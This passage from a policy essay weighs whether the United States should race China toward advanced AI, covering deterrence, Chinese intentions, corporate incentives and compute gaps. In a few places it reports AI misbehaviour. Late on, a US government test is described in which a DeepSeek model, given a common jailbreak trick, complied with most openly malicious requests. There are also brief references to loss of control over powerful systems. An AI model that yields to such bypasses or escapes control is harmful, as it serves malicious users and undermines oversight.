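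Supporters of racing have two good replies. The feedback described above could turn a lead of a few months into a lead of many capability levels. Some military abilities may also have thresholds. For example, a system that finds nearly all of a rival's missile submarines may be of limited use, while a slightly better one that finds them all could change the balance of power. The capability-level argument is therefore strongest if AI progresses steadily and its military uses improve gradually.

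### Nuclear weapons, factories and armed forces

Even a country with much better AI would find it hard to conquer a nuclear power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that the leading country might need a swift and very large advantage, enough to produce new kinds of weapons or much better strategic decisions. Graylin, a technology executive with long experience in China, points out in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. It never gave the United States control over the Soviet Union. Graylin also expects that an AI-assisted attack on China's infrastructure would bring devastating retaliation even if it succeeded.

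Powerful AI might weaken this protection. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how it could help locate warheads, missiles and submarines, and how autonomous weapons could strike command systems very quickly. An attacker would still need almost perfect results. If a country had 500 warheads and an attack destroyed 98 per cent of them, ten would remain, and the attacker would need great confidence in its missile defences to accept that risk.

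Nuclear weapons also do little to deter pressure short of war. No government could credibly threaten a nuclear strike over lost export markets or a cyberattack that shut down its banks for a week. A lead in AI could therefore give China considerable power over the United States without defeating the American nuclear deterrent. That power would probably harm Americans less than conquest would, so anyone who counts it in d should use a lower value for hostility, h.

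Manufacturing is another obstacle. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who conclude from the history of general-purpose technologies (those used throughout an economy, like electricity) that AI is unlikely to bring military dominance quickly. A strong military needs large numbers of its most important weapons, such as drones, and robotics has progressed more slowly than software. Bauschard likewise points out that for Amodei's drones, someone has to obtain the minerals, build the factories, train the engineers and move the finished equipment to the battlefield.

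One reply is that AGI could speed up robotics and manufacturing too, since it could design machines and direct the people who build them. Another is that cyberweapons don't need factories. The record on cyberweapons so far supports the sceptics. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that few cyberattacks have had a very large impact, even in wars between countries with advanced cyber forces. Graylin adds that leads in cyber capabilities have been short. In spring 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model stood out for its ability to find and exploit software weaknesses, but OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.5 soon scored about as well on benchmarks. Past attacks are weaker evidence, though, about what much stronger AI systems could do.

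If production is the main obstacle to turning better AI into military power, China is better placed than the United States to overcome it. China accounts for 54 per cent of the world's new industrial robots, according to Graylin, and each year it adds more electricity capacity than all other countries combined. An American lead in AI would therefore bring less military advantage than an equal Chinese lead.

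Bureaucracy can also reduce the value of a lead. Graylin writes that the American military can take more than 12 months to certify a model for national security use, and cites reports that it planned recent operations in Iran with a model 20 months old. By the time the military could use a new system, its lead over rival systems might be gone. A government that feared defeat could shorten the process. Graylin says Chinese agencies already face far fewer delays. He presents this as a reason to doubt the value of an American lead, but it is also a reason to think that China could make more use of a lead of its own.

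### Slow institutions and the benefits of coming second

Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to transform society, but only as fast as people and organisations change. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by Narayanan and Kapoor, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which it regards as transformative but still "normal". If AI follows that pattern, a country that is six months behind in the laboratory may suffer no disadvantage, because neither country will have put the new systems to much use by then.

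People who expect superintelligence reply that it would remove such obstacles. Kapoor and colleagues note that many heads of AI companies predict a century's progress within a few years. A more modest reply is that institutions differ, and a country that reformed its own while its rival did not could gain a great deal from the same AI. Kapoor and colleagues themselves want to make drug testing faster. Slow adoption also limits some uses more than others. A hospital needs approval and trained staff before it can benefit from AI, but an attacker who uses AI against that hospital's computers needs neither.

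In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) give the country that builds AGI first a payoff of A and the other country a payoff of B, the benefit of adopting AGI after its rival has built it. The prize for coming first is therefore A − B, which may be much less than A. The country that comes second may even do better than the first. The researchers cite an estimate that AI could be worth $17.1 trillion to $25.6 trillion a year worldwide, but this does not measure the prize for coming first, because a country can share in those gains without inventing the technology.

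Their main model assumes that A is larger than B, but they call the opposite case plausible. For example, suppose AGI is worth 100 to each country. The leader spends 30 on developing it and gains 15 by using it earlier, while the follower spends 5 on imitation. The leader ends up with 85 and the follower with 95, so each would prefer the other to go first.

This result depends on the leader allowing the follower to catch up. A country that gained a decisive strategic advantage could withhold its technology or prevent the rival from building its own. The second-mover argument therefore assumes that d is small, so it isn't separate evidence that d is small. If d is small for other reasons, such as nuclear deterrence or slow factories, the argument shows that coming first could be worth less than nothing in purely economic terms.

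### Eight possible worlds

Jake Sullivan, US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman, who built AI systems for the US government, offer a way to organise these disagreements in their Foreign Affairs essay, *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They ask whether AI will accelerate towards superintelligence or plateau, whether rivals will find breakthroughs easy or hard to copy, and whether China is racing to the frontier or concentrating on other things. Two answers to each question give eight possible worlds, and Sullivan and Feldman recommend a different American policy for each.

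| World | AI progress | Catching up | China | Recommended American policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Consider a new Manhattan Project and perhaps a restraint agreement |
| 2 | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Develop at a measured pace, with room for restraint |
| 3 | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Race defensively and strengthen society's resilience |
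| 4 | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | Consider holding back, or use a brief lead to build defences; invest in robotics and exports |
| 5 | Plateau | Hard | Racing | Fund research steadily and get AI into wide use early |
| 6 | Plateau | Hard | Not racing | Use a comfortable lead for safety and shared prosperity |
| 7 | Plateau | Easy | Racing | Keep pace at the frontier and spread American AI worldwide |
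| 8 | Plateau | Easy | Not racing | Spread trusted systems and let expected revenue guide investment |

The case for acceleration is strongest in World 1, where China is trying to reach superintelligence and the loser might never catch up. It is weaker in World 3, because any lead would be brief. Sullivan and Feldman still recommend racing there, since even a short period behind would leave the United States vulnerable. In Worlds 2 and 4, AI is just as powerful, but the United States can be more cautious because China is not trying to get there first. Spreading AI through the economy and to other countries matters most in Worlds 5, 7 and 8. In World 7 the United States also has to race, because China could otherwise use better models to threaten its security.

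The question about progress is still open. Segal reports in *The AI Balance of Power* that many AI company leaders expect current methods to keep working, which could produce superintelligence within three to five years, while other researchers are more sceptical. Sullivan and Feldman advise officials to choose the world they think most likely, test each policy against it, and then check how badly the policy would turn out in the most dangerous worlds. Intelligence agencies would watch for signs that the odds had changed.

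A single estimate of d could mislead those officials, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose d is 0.8 if superintelligence is possible and hard to copy, and 0.3 if it is possible but easy to copy. If AI reaches a plateau instead, d is 0.15 when copying is hard and 0.05 when it is easy. With a 50 per cent chance of superintelligence and a 40 per cent chance that copying is hard, the average is about 0.30. More than half of that average comes from the case where superintelligence is possible and hard to copy, which has a probability of only 20 per cent. The average is well below the 0.58 that racing needed in the earlier example, but the 0.8 in that case is well above it.

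The eight worlds in the table are not fully separate. Whether China races depends partly on whether it expects superintelligence and thinks it could catch up later. Sullivan and Feldman expect that if the United States reached superintelligence in World 2, China would start racing almost immediately. American policy can also move the United States from one world to another, for example if export controls make it harder for China to catch up.

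A more serious limitation is that the three questions leave out how dangerous superintelligence would be. Sullivan and Feldman do discuss loss of control and suggest that a future version could distinguish between beneficial and dangerous superintelligence. Without that distinction, the framework can show where winning would be worth most, but racing could still be a mistake in World 1.

### A finish line or an open-ended competition

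In a race with a finish line, winning means gaining a decisive strategic advantage and keeping the rival from gaining one. This happens once, and the margin hardly matters. If W is 0.8, a country that arrives a week too late loses 80 per cent of the value of a safe win, as does one that arrives five years too late.

In open-ended competition, a country loses more the later it adopts AI. Suppose AI will eventually raise a country's income by 10 per cent. If the country adopts it a year after its rival, it loses about 10 per cent of one year's income and then enjoys the same benefit. A small delay for safety would therefore lose it little, but in a race with a finish line the same delay could lose it nearly everything.

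Graylin believes the contest over AI has no finish line, and he distinguishes four kinds of competition. In a simple race, the winner is the first to reach a benchmark. In an arms race, each side relies on secrecy and tries to deny technology to the other. An innovation race has many rounds and can have many winners. A platform race never ends, and a country succeeds when developers and industries around the world build on its systems. He argues that the United States has invested heavily in the first two kinds while China increasingly competes in the other two. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* similarly describes Chinese developers as racing to make other kinds of progress.

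A country can lead in one of these competitions and trail in another. Bauschard imagines that the United States has the best model for difficult mathematics while China has AI in more factories, vehicles, schools and hospitals. Neither would have won in any final sense, and which country was ahead would depend on the purpose.

Open-ended competition can still do lasting damage to a country that keeps falling behind. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, criticises the belief in Washington that the United States could "lock in" its advantages and stay dominant, but it also imagines two outcomes for 2035, "winning" and "game over". Years of lost markets, talent and industrial capacity could leave a country dependent on its rival even if no single breakthrough decided the contest. That would be a reason to compete hard over many years, but it would not justify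 taking a large risk to build one system a few months sooner.

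## What a Chinese lead would cost the United States

How much a Chinese victory would hurt the United States also depends on hostility, h, or how badly Americans would fare if China gained lasting power over them. *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China comes out on top. Taken literally, that makes both d and h equal to 1, the highest possible loss.

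People who speak of "the China threat" usually combine three beliefs:

1. China would use dominant AI badly.
2. China is racing to get it.
3. China would race for it even if the United States held back.

How badly China would behave if it led in AI is a separate question from how it would respond to American restraint. A ruthless government might have no plan to build AGI, and a fairly mild one might race because it feared being dominated. The answer to the first question determines h, while the answer to the second determines p₀, America's chance of winning if it holds back.

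In the earlier worked example, p₀, America's chance of winning if it holds back, was 0.6. Suppose this is a weighted average of 0.4 if China races and 0.9 if China holds back too. The chance that China would race alone is then 60 per cent. With the other inputs unchanged, racing is the better policy for the United States if W is above 0.53. If the chance that China would race alone were 90 per cent, this threshold would fall to 0.31. At 30 per cent it would exceed 1, and no amount of hostility could justify racing. Even if W is 0.81, the earlier figure for powerful AI and a hostile China, restraint is better when the chance that China would race alone is below about 45 per cent.

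China's present behaviour is only indirect evidence on this point, because China might be racing now in response to the United States.

### The case for high hostility

Authoritarian rulers have always needed people to carry out surveillance and punishment, and those people can refuse, leak secrets or change sides. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, argues that powerful AI may remove this limit on their power. Its main example is Xinjiang, in western China, where security agencies have combined facial recognition, biometric records and communications surveillance to control ethnic minorities. The paper adds that the Chinese Communist Party already uses AI for censorship and hacking, and that Chinese exports of surveillance technology have helped autocrats elsewhere suppress dissent.

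Automated repression could also make such a government permanent. An authoritarian government with a 2 per cent chance of losing power each year has about an 87 per cent chance of falling within a century. If AI cut the yearly chance to 0.1 per cent, the chance over a century would be about 10 per cent. A loss that might last for many generations should be given a much higher h than one that Americans could expect to reverse.

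Repression inside China does not by itself harm Americans, so anyone arguing for a high h must also explain how China could use its power abroad. Anthropic points to the Chinese military, which is buying commercial AI systems and has used models from the Chinese company DeepSeek to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Anthropic expects that a government could field a new targeting or hacking capability within weeks, much faster than the American certification process Graylin describes.

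Anthropic also considers what would have happened if a Chinese company had built a model like Mythos first. In this scenario, the Party would have had early access to the model's hacking abilities and could have used them against American infrastructure. Using Mythos, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. The scenario is persuasive about what China could do, since the ability already exists, but it doesn't show how far China would go. OpenAI's quick progress with GPT-5.5 also suggests that the advantage might have been short-lived.

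Taiwan is the most likely place for China to use a military advantage. The Chinese government claims the island and has not ruled out taking it by force. If AI gave China a good chance of defeating an American intervention, Chinese leaders might be more willing to attack. The United States could then lose a democratic partner, the confidence of its allies in Asia, and much of its chip supply, because Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips. These losses would be heavy, but much less severe than Chinese rule over America.

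Amodei wrote in September 2026 that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". He argued that Chinese projects would run alignment risks that American companies are working to prevent, and that if the projects avoided those risks, they could dominate democracies militarily. The first reason concerns the catastrophe probability, r, and only the second concerns W. Bauschard doubts the military argument but agrees that democracies need enough AI capability to deter aggression. The military argument also depends on China having a motive to use its power against the United States.

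People who argue for a high h can point to a defensive motive. Even if Chinese leaders have no wish to rule the United States, they might see a free and powerful America as a constant threat to their own rule, and use a temporary advantage to weaken the country permanently.

### The case for lower hostility

Some critics describe American fears as "China Derangement Syndrome". They argue that people who warn of a Chinese victory switch between several outcomes: China could take control of the American government, become so rich and admired that other countries copy its institutions, or mainly use AI to make its own government impossible to overthrow.

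These outcomes imply very different values of h. Suppose Americans would lose 95 per cent of the outcome's value under Chinese control, 40 per cent if China set the terms of trade and diplomacy, and 10 per cent if China merely secured itself. If these outcomes had probabilities of 25, 35 and 40 per cent, h would be about 0.42. In the earlier example with powerful AI, racing made sense only if h was at least 0.58. If the two milder outcomes kept the same proportion to each other, the probability of outright Chinese control would have to be nearly 50 per cent for h to reach that figure.

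The critics think outright control is unlikely because China has rarely tried to govern or overthrow distant states. It has not fought a major war since invading Vietnam in 1979. It has one acknowledged overseas military base, in Djibouti, and one mutual-defence treaty, with North Korea, while the United States has hundreds of bases and a large network of allies. China spends about 1.7 per cent of its income on its military, about half the American share, and has settled most of its land borders through compromise. The critics also cite Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, who wrote that Americans feel an obligation to spread their values everywhere while China does not seek converts to its institutions.

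*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* argues that authoritarianism is an internal characteristic of a country and does not show that the country threatens others. It notes that Amodei himself thinks the Chinese people are the most likely victims of the Party's AI-enabled repression.

But China may have shown restraint in the past because it was weak. Between 1950 and 1979 it fought in Korea and against India, the Soviet Union and Vietnam, all close to its borders, where its forces could reach. In 1898 the United States defeated Spain and took the Philippines, though three years earlier a European might have dismissed it as a distant country with a tiny army. Dominant AI would remove many of the limits that have held China back, so its past conduct may be a poor guide to how it would then act.

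A rough calculation shows how much this reply weakens the historical evidence. Suppose someone starts with even odds that China is ambitious or peaceable. If a peaceable country would show restraint 95 per cent of the time and an ambitious but weak one 70 per cent, seeing restraint from a weak China raises the probability that it is peaceable only from 50 to 58 per cent. If China were strong, and an ambitious strong country would show restraint only 20 per cent of the time, the same observation would raise the probability to 83 per cent. China's conduct in the 2020s, with a much larger navy and economy, is therefore better evidence than its conduct in the 1980s.

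Chinese leaders regard Taiwan as unfinished business from their civil war, so an attack on it would not show that they wanted to govern American territory. But the Party has also pressured foreign companies not to describe Taiwan as a country, which shows that it is willing to restrict speech outside China when its own claims are at stake.

Another argument for worrying less about a Chinese lead is that the Party fears losing power. It has spent decades preventing any rival centre of authority from forming in China, and a superintelligence that nobody could control would be such a rival. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, reports that China's minister of state security listed six main risks from AI, including one to the security of the political regime. The government has also publicised court rulings that protect workers from being replaced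 by AI, which suggests it will accept slower adoption for the sake of social stability.

Leaders' fear might not make laboratories safe, though. Officials in authoritarian systems often hide bad news from their superiors, as Soviet officials did before and after Chernobyl. Leaders might also decide that AI could enforce loyalty better than people can, and want more of it. Anthropic reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese AI companies had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. In a US government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. However, that test measured protection against misuse, so it provides little evidence about whether developers could lose control of a much stronger system.

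If the argument about the Party's caution is right, that caution lowers r in a world where China leads but does little to lower h. A Party with firm control of its AI could still use it against other countries, perhaps more effectively. Amodei's two reasons conflict in the same way, because the more likely Chinese developers are to lose control of their AI, the less likely the Chinese government is to dominate anyone with it.

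### The other half of the comparison

Hostility here is a comparison between a Chinese lead and an American one, so it also depends on how an American government would use dominant AI. Dominant AI would free American rulers, as well as Chinese ones, from relying on loyal police and soldiers. Elections, courts and a free press make abuse less likely in the United States, but they depend on officials who refuse unlawful orders.

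Suppose the outcome for Americans is worth 100 points if their government uses such power well, 40 if it abuses the power, and 20 under Chinese dominance. If their government is certain to use the power well, a Chinese victory leaves Americans 80 points worse off than an American one. If there is a 30 per cent chance of abuse, an American victory is worth 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 40 = 82 points on average, so a Chinese victory leaves them 62 points worse off.

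This weakens the case for racing more than it lowers h, which falls only from 0.80 to 0.76. Using the probabilities in the worked example, and assuming that a lead always becomes power and that catastrophe is worth minus 100 points, racing gains 5.2 points if good use is certain and 2.7 points if there is a 30 per cent chance of abuse. Racing loses if abuse is more than about 62 per cent likely, because the risk of abuse reduces the expected value of a lead but leaves catastrophe just as bad.

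A company or faction that seized dominant AI could deprive Americans of much of what they hoped to protect by winning the race. Amodei recognises this problem. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* describes the central demand of his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* as being that democracies should use AI only in ways that do not make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He wrote in the essay that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me", but also named AI companies as a further tier of risk, because they control data centres, expertise and daily contact with huge numbers of users (Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026)).

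Some people in other countries would be much safer under American dominance than under Chinese dominance, while others might fear both. These differences matter mainly to the moral case for racing, though Americans would also suffer if allies lost trust in the United States and turned away from it.

### Whether China is racing

Several Chinese companies openly aim to build AGI or something beyond it. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, presented a roadmap to superintelligence whose final stage is AI that improves itself and surpasses human abilities. Alibaba was already planning to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on AI and cloud computing over three years. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu AI have also said they are pursuing AGI.

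Wu's roadmap shows that Alibaba, one of China's largest companies, wants superintelligence and can pay for a serious attempt to build it, but not that the government shares this goal. Wu also had a commercial reason to announce the roadmap, since Alibaba sells the computing services that such AI would need.

The Chinese government's plans give AGI little attention. The AI+ Initiative, its most detailed national AI strategy, promotes the use of AI across industries, with the economy and China's demographic problems as the most urgent concerns. According to Transformer, it does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan that China released in March 2026 does promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but commits the state to no particular method. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.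 Transformer also finds no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, a step it considers necessary for any serious state-led AGI project.

In *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*, Kulacki (2025) reports a similar account from a Chinese university expert he heard at a meeting in Tokyo. The expert said that the large Chinese companies were pursuing AGI, but that the idea was not driving Party policy. The expert added that hundreds of smaller firms were competing to sell useful products, and that Chinese companies in general paid more attention to robotics and other "embodied" AI.

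These sources are good evidence that China had no open crash programme for AGI, but they cannot rule out a secret one, and a single unnamed expert may not know what the leadership intends. Plans can also change quickly. Kulacki wrote before the release of Mythos. After the release, a Chinese cybersecurity analyst quoted by Anthropic compared the American advantage to "a fully automatic Gatling gun". China could still do harm while emphasising applications, since factories full of AI-controlled robots could also produce drones.

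China's investment in AI suggests a much smaller effort than America's. In 2025, private investment in AI was about $286 billion in the United States and $12 billion in China. Even with a high estimate of $56 billion in Chinese government funding, China's total was only about a quarter of American private investment. It is therefore hard to believe that China was doing everything it could to win a race to AGI. But a country can race with less money than its rival, especially if its engineers and electricity cost less. China may also have spent less because it couldn't buy enough advanced chips, and its low private investment may reflect its capital markets more than the Party's aims.

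China's response to American chips is more revealing because the government had to choose between goals. When the United States allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China, the Chinese government resisted the imports to protect its domestic chip industry, even though Chinese AI companies wanted more computing power. Anthropic cites an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying restricted American chips "huge, really huge". A government that expected the contest to end within two or three years would have had a strong reason to accept the chips.

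The refusal could still be part of a longer race. A government that expected AGI in ten years might sensibly give up some speed now to avoid depending on a rival that could cut off its chip supply. The refusal is therefore evidence against a short sprint, but weaker evidence about China's long-term ambition.

Chinese companies do work hard to stay near the frontier. In September 2026 the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American models through distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless and said that many AI companies use the technique, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Distillation would show that a company wants to catch up, but not that it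 is spending what it would take to pass the leader, because distillation is a cheap way to follow.

On balance, it seems that China's companies are competing hard while its government puts AI's usefulness and independence from American suppliers ahead of reaching AGI first. The government's priorities could change quickly if Chinese leaders came to believe that AGI was near. Even Anthropic, which wants the United States to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, warns that the word "race" gives a false impression of a finish line.

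### What China would do if the United States held back

After Amodei called for an AI slowdown in a September 2026 essay, Chinese officials and experts commented directly on American restraint. China's Foreign Ministry condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and asked all parties to work together. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commerce Ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei wanted Chinese cooperation while proposing limits on chips, computing power and models that would widen America's lead.

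These responses do not show that China would reject mutual restraint. Amodei had paired his proposal with tighter export controls, and a country that refuses to be kept behind may still accept limits that bind both sides equally. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, quoted by ABC7 Los Angeles, asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States was also restricting China's access to computing power. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to refuse any agreement on pace that leaves it permanently behind.

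Other Chinese statements are less encouraging. At a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December 2026, Gao Wen, a member of China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount" and opposed restrictions that hinder it "because of one concern or another". Faisal (2026), in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, reports that Gao wanted regulation to make AI systems trustworthy without holding back the technology. Gao advises the government and does not set its policy, but his view is hard to reconcile with the hope that China would slow down simply because the United States did.

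China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, was more conciliatory after Xi Jinping's visit to the United States that September. He asked the two countries to "jointly install guardrails and brakes" and avoid an arms race (*China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026)). Such a statement commits China to nothing, and a diplomat might make it because China wants restraint or because China wants the United States to relax its controls. The official attacks on Amodei are also hard to interpret, since a government that privately favoured a deal might still denounce the first offer.

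China could overtake the United States without racing if the United States stopped. If the United States is six months ahead and halts completely, China will catch up in six months at its ordinary speed. If the United States slows to half speed, China will need a year. The belief that China is not racing is therefore a weak reason for the United States to take a long pause alone, though a stronger one for a modest slowdown.

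The answer also depends on how much Chinese companies rely on American work. If distillation were the main source of their progress, slower American development would slow them as well. In the example, if the United States moved at half speed and China fell to three-quarters of its former speed, China would take two years to catch up. Chan, a Brookings researcher, told the House select committee on China that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent and does not fully explain Chinese progress. He pointed to published innovations that American researchers recognise, and to the large share of Chinese researchers at leading conferences. China would therefore probably keep advancing by itself, though perhaps more slowly.

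### How Americans form their view of the threat

Most voters and members of Congress cannot inspect Chinese laboratories, so they depend on intelligence agencies, research groups and companies for information about them. Many of the companies have something to sell. Transformer reports that in 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was just a sales pitch.

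Technology companies have used the Chinese threat to argue against regulation and for more military spending. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, described an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Mark Zuckerberg warned senators in 2018 that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would leave America behind Chinese competitors. The defence contractors Palantir and Scale AI called for more military spending on AI and won large contracts. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, on the grounds that it would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's proposals for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times.

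Anthropic and Nvidia both say they want the United States to stay ahead of China, but they disagree about chip exports. Anthropic wants tighter controls, and its representative, Chhabra (2025), told the Senate that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Nvidia, which makes such chips, has called export controls "misguided" and argued that America wins by sharing its technology. An official who already believes in the race still has to decide whether tighter controls would help the United States win it.

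People also move between the organisations that describe the threat and the government that responds to it. Transformer names Chhabra among the researchers who took technology posts in the Biden White House, and he later spoke for Anthropic. This may mean only that few people know the subject well, but it can also leave a government hearing the same assumptions from its advisers, research institutes and the companies it regulates.

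The warnings may still be true even though the companies profit from them. If a company would warn about China whether or not China was dangerous, its warning should neither raise nor lower an official's estimate of the danger. Officials need to check a company's factual claims separately. Surveillance in Xinjiang is well documented, and a US agency ran the test of DeepSeek's safeguards that Anthropic cites. Anthropic's prediction that a Chinese lead would let authoritarian governments shape the world's rules for AI is much harder to check.

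A warning deserves more weight when it goes against the speaker's interests. The slowdown Amodei called for could hurt his company, which makes money from better models, but a market leader may gain if everyone has to slow down together. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei published his essay. Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecoms expert, thought no company would really slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running" (quoted by Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*).

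Those who dispute the threat have interests too. Qi writes for the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, and China would benefit if Americans stopped worrying and lifted their export controls. Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also supported two of the research groups Transformer describes as influential in the race story.

The "missile gap" of the late 1950s shows how such judgements can go wrong. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, many American officials and politicians believed that it was pulling far ahead in long-range nuclear missiles. Official forecasts allowed for hundreds of Soviet missiles by the early 1960s. The US Air Force, which stood to receive much of the money for a response, gave some of the highest estimates, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged such estimates by boasting about missile production. John F. Kennedy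 campaigned on the gap in 1960. In September 1961, American intelligence, using satellite photographs, put the Soviet force at only 10 to 25 launchers, which meant that the United States was ahead.

The mistake was to overestimate how fast the Soviet Union was building its arsenal, which corresponds to the belief that China is racing. It did not mean that the Soviet Union was friendly, and the Soviet arsenal later became enormous. Americans have also underestimated Soviet speed. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, several years before most American analysts expected.

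Satellites could settle the argument over missiles because launchers were large and stood in the open. Satellites can also find data centres, but they cannot show whether the computers inside are training a superintelligence or answering customers' questions. American intelligence would have to look for other signs that China was racing, such as an order to pool computing power from rival companies, a sudden willingness to import American chips, or leading researchers disappearing from public work.

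## How far acceleration changes who wins

Racing can be worthwhile only if it makes an American win more likely. The earlier worked example used an assumed increase in the win probability, p, from 0.6 to 0.8. The true increase depends on how far ahead the United States already is and how much of any extra lead it could keep.

### The gap in late 2026

Most measurements of the gap compare closed models, which companies offer only through their own services, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. The best open-weight models now come from China, so the comparison roughly indicates the gap between the two countries.

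Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counts the days open-weight models took to match closed models' earlier scores. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single index of capability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looks at the length of tasks models can complete.

| What the comparison covers | How far open-weight models trail | Source |
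|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores, 3 December 2026 | 93 days (China's Kimi K3.1 Pro); 177 days (Amazon's Ergo) | Raschka |
| Capability index, average since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Length of tasks, September 2026 | 4.4 months | Mozilla |

Amodei (2026) allows for a larger gap in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writing that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. All these figures could be too high or too low. Anthropic reports that Chinese developers are starting to keep their best models closed. If so, comparisons based on open-weight models overstate how far behind China is. But American companies may also have stronger unreleased models, which would make the gap larger than it appears.

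Public benchmarks can make a follower look closer to the leader than it is, because developers may tune their models to tests they can see. A forum post, *How far behind are open models?*, compared results on 17 benchmarks. Open models trailed by about 4 to 6 months on the public ones but by 8 to 10 months on those with private data.

How much a four-month lag on benchmarks matters in use also depends on the task. Mozilla finds that open and closed models both suffice for tasks that take less than eight hours, so many users would notice no gap. At first, only closed models could handle tasks of 8 to 12 hours. In cybersecurity, a model behind the frontier can already be dangerous. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the updates.

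A country also needs chips to run its models. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) expected Chinese models to match American ones that year, but argued that the United States would keep an advantage because it owned far more chips. If two countries had equally good models but one had ten times the computing power, that country could run ten times as many copies at once, and use them to do AI research or look for weaknesses in the other's networks.

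China hopes to make up for its lag in models by using them more widely. Astral Codex Ten describes a "fast follow" strategy, in which China accepts being one or two years behind on models and tries to win by putting them into robots, drones and missile systems sooner. The gap between the US and China in using AI could therefore be larger or smaller than the gap on benchmarks, and China may be ahead in some industries.

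### Chips and data centres

The gap in computing power is much wider. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, written for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has computing power equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90 per cent confidence range of 36,000 to 141,000. They estimated the site's electrical capacity from satellite images of its rooftop cooling equipment, and inferred which chips it probably contains from estimates of Huawei's chip sales over time. The site is probably one of China's largest, but it has only about 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

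Chip production is a better guide to each country's total computing power than a comparison of two sites. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with the combined power of 880,000 H100s. Nvidia's output for the year is equivalent to about 23 million H100s, so Huawei produces less than 4 per cent as much computing power. Huawei's main constraint is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that supplies an AI chip with data. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reports that Huawei has put off selling its AI chips abroad because it cannot meet demand at home.

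Chinese companies also use foreign chips, some smuggled. Astral Codex Ten cites a projection by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if smuggling stopped, but 10 times as much if it continued. China is much closer to the United States in data centre buildings and electricity. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts over 24 gigawatts of data centre capacity in China and 56 gigawatts in the United States, a ratio of 2.3 to 1.

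The United States has a smaller lead in models than its advantage in chips would suggest. Astral Codex Ten equates a tenfold advantage in computing power with a lead of one to two years. By the same conversion, a four-month lead corresponds to only 1.5 to 2.2 times as much computing power. The lead is smaller partly because several American companies share the country's chips and use many of them to serve customers, and partly because American advances reach China.

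### How a lead leaks away

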